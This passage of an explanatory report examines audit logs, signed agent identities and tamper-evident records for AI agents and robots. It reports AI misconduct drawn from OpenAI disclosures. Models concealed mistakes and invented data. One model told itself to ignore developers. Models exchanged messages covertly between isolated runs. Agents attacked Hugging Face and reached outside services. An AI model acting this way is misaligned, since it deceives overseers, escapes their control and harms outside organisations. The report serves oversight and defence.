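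A hash tree can show whether anyone has altered the logged entries, but it cannot reveal an update that nobody logged. OpenAI had a similar gap in the audit logs it provides to business customers. In November 2025, it split a large service into smaller ones and set one value incorrectly, so one of the new services dropped its audit events. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alarm for a fall in the number of events. OpenAI opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the gap.

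An operator can make gaps in the record visible. Robots can refuse any package that arrives without proof of a log entry. Each robot can number its reports, so that a jump from 412 to 414 reveals a missing one, and an alarm can sound when a robot stops reporting. The operator can also compare the log with the robots' attestations. If robot 60 is running a component whose hash is not in the log, it has installed something unrecorded. This comparison misses instructions that an agent reads from a website.

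A log entry can also be false from the start. If the test machine signs a report of 3,000 trials that it never ran, the tree will preserve the false report unchanged.

### Who stands behind an agent's name

Log entries need a reliable name for each agent. *Who's really calling?* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes the agent card, a file that lists an agent's skills and how to contact it, so that other agents can find it. Red Hat compares it to a business card, on which anyone can claim to be a doctor. Red Hat's experimental system therefore ties each card to an approved account on the cluster of computers where the agent runs, and signs the card so that any later edit can be detected.

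This does not protect against someone who alters the card before the agent starts. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) adds a signature from the build system:

1. The automated workflow that builds the agent proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from GitHub, which hosts the code.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
3. The workflow signs the card, together with its provenance: the repository, the exact revision and the workflow that produced it.
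4. Rekor records the signature, the certificate and the provenance.
5. The workflow discards the private key, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

The system checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry before the card becomes active. Rekor's Merkle tree makes alterations detectable but does not prevent them, although Red Hat calls Rekor immutable.

Red Hat deliberately lets the system accept cards that have no Sigstore signature, even in strict mode, so that teams can switch over gradually. This leaves a large gap, because an attacker who can replace a signed card could substitute an unsigned one and still pass this check. The other signature, which the agent's own workload makes when it starts, may not help either. Red Hat explained in May that a legitimate workload can end up serving an altered card. An operator who uses the scheme for peer updates should set a date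 after which robots reject everything unsigned.

The signature also identifies a workflow rather than a person. If robot 117 submits a repair and the workflow builds it, Rekor records which workflow ran and which revision it used. To learn who wrote and approved that revision, the auditor has to check the source history, which is why SLSA's source track matters here. Neither signature shows that the agent can do what is described on its card, and Red Hat has left that problem to separate work.

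Standards for identifying agents are at an early stage. In February 2026, a centre at NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, limit what they may do, and link their actions to the person who authorised them. The paper only proposes a project, so operators cannot yet certify a fleet against it.

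### Records that a unit can edit

OpenClaw keeps its audit log in an ordinary folder on the computer where the agent runs. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined the source code from March 2026 and concluded that a compromised agent could overwrite or delete log entries. OpenClaw can confine an agent to an isolated environment, but does not do so by default. Ge does not report any case of an agent tampering with the log.

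An agent can leave a bad record without being compromised. OpenAI reported that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, made up missing historical data and hid differences between versions of their sources, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These faults were in the models' work rather than in audit logs, but a robot that writes its own test report could do the same things there.

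Ge proposes recording every use of a tool, with its inputs, its result, the time and the agent's identity, in a store that accepts new entries but no edits. For real deployments, Ge suggests write-once cloud storage, which prevents entries from being deleted before a set date. The software that passes the agent's requests to its tools has to make the entries, because an agent that reports on itself can leave things out.

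Ge measured about 18 milliseconds of delay for the whole system, excluding the language model that judges each action, so delay is a weak excuse for not keeping a log. But the prototype wrote its log to append-only files on the same machine, so the experiment did not test whether the log would survive an attacker who takes over that machine.

Another part of Ge's design is less suitable for audits. Agents authenticate messages to each other with a code computed from a shared secret key. The receiver can be sure that a message came from someone with the key, but the receiver has the key too. If robot 12 presents a harmful repair with a valid code and blames robot 117, an auditor can't tell which of them wrote it. A signature made with robot 117's private key would show that robot 117 was responsible, unless somebody had stolen that key.

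Drones out of contact can't send their records to a distant store, but they can make later changes to those records detectable. Each drone combines its log entries into one running hash, as the security chip does with software components, and sends the latest value to its neighbours once a minute. A captured drone can rewrite its log, but the new log won't produce the values that the neighbours hold, so the drone can hide only what happened since the last exchange. If a drone crashes, the neighbours' hashes can't restore its log entries, so the drones should also send one another full copies of the entries about updates, which are only a few kilobytes each.

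### What OpenAI has found in its own logs

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases. Few of these cases involve one unit updating another, but the search is a good test of how well a company with ample resources can find out what its agents did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the review goes back to November 2025.

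The reported numbers kept rising. Reuters put the count at about two dozen incidents in mid-September. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, said that by the end of the month OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations and expected the review to take several months. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* stated that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. These figures may not count the same thing, and OpenAI has said that notifying an organisation does not mean a security incident occurred.

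Two of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September come close to being peer updates. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into 27 of its own context summaries, the notes a model uses to continue a long task. Some of these instructions told it to ignore messages from its developers. In the other, models used an internal software repository as a message board, exchanging requests and answers between training runs that should have been separate, much like the agents on the unauthorised board in July. Only a record of what a model reads and writes would reveal either incident, because a list of installed software versions would show no change.

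Outsiders can find detailed evidence of what an AI agent did without being able to tell whose agent it was. The evaluation company Transluce found data on the open web with new details of what OpenAI's agents had done on US government websites, and told OpenAI about it. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that Transluce also found activity that it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

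The published timings give some idea of where better records would have helped. The last column is an inference from them.

| Event | Delay | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| A service drops audit events from November 2025 | About three months until OpenAI opened an incident | An alarm when the number of entries falls |
| An agent gains access to non-public Medicare statistics in Australia on 18 June | 54 days until OpenAI found it | A log of each agent's outside connections, with regular checks |
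| The same event | 30 more days until OpenAI told the government | A deadline for notification |
| Agents attack Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | A week after the attack until OpenAI traced it to its agents | A log of outside connections, linked to each agent |
| An agent reaches an outside chatbot on 20 September | 15 minutes until the alert, but about two and a half hours until the run stopped | Permission for the monitor or the first reviewer to stop a run |

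In the September case, a person began examining the alert three minutes after it appeared, so the record was adequate and the response was slow. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI had misread some earlier alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes concluded that it had not got out, although the log was accurate and the agent had contacted outside services.

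OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* has since set out a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones can take longer. The framework is voluntary, and the Medicare case, which involved another party, might well have fallen into the slowest group.

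California's complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" and had published a technical report and an independent one. The dispute shows that a complete log is of limited use to the public while the company that keeps it decides who may read it.

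OpenAI then agreed to let four outside organisations work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the access can include monitoring systems, and that one of the four, Apollo Research, will see behaviour the monitors flagged and records of when the company intervened. Apollo will assess whether the existing safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. This would be a better check than another internal review if Apollo can also examine a sample of what the monitors did not flag.

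### What the law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes some of these records compulsory for new machines, including warehouse robots. A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. It must also be able to keep a log of such interventions, and of each version of its safety software installed after the sale, for five years after installation. If a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, it must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

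The five-year log would show that a robot received version 15 of its braking software, but the regulation does not require the log to record which robot wrote it or on what evidence. UN Regulation No 156 has the same limit for cars. It requires a manufacturer to know which version each vehicle has, but not how another vehicle might have produced it. New camera settings may also fall outside the definition of safety software, even if they make a robot brake late.

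Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

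Article 12 does not require logs to be kept where the system can't edit them, so a folder like OpenClaw's might satisfy its wording. The Act also requires logs to be kept for only six months, unless other law requires longer. OpenAI's review in October 2026 went back eleven months, and a company that had deleted its logs after six would have had nothing from before April. The attacker in the XZ case worked on the project for more than two years before anyone noticed. An operator whose units write repairs for one another should keep the record of each update for as long as any unit runs that update or a later revision of it.
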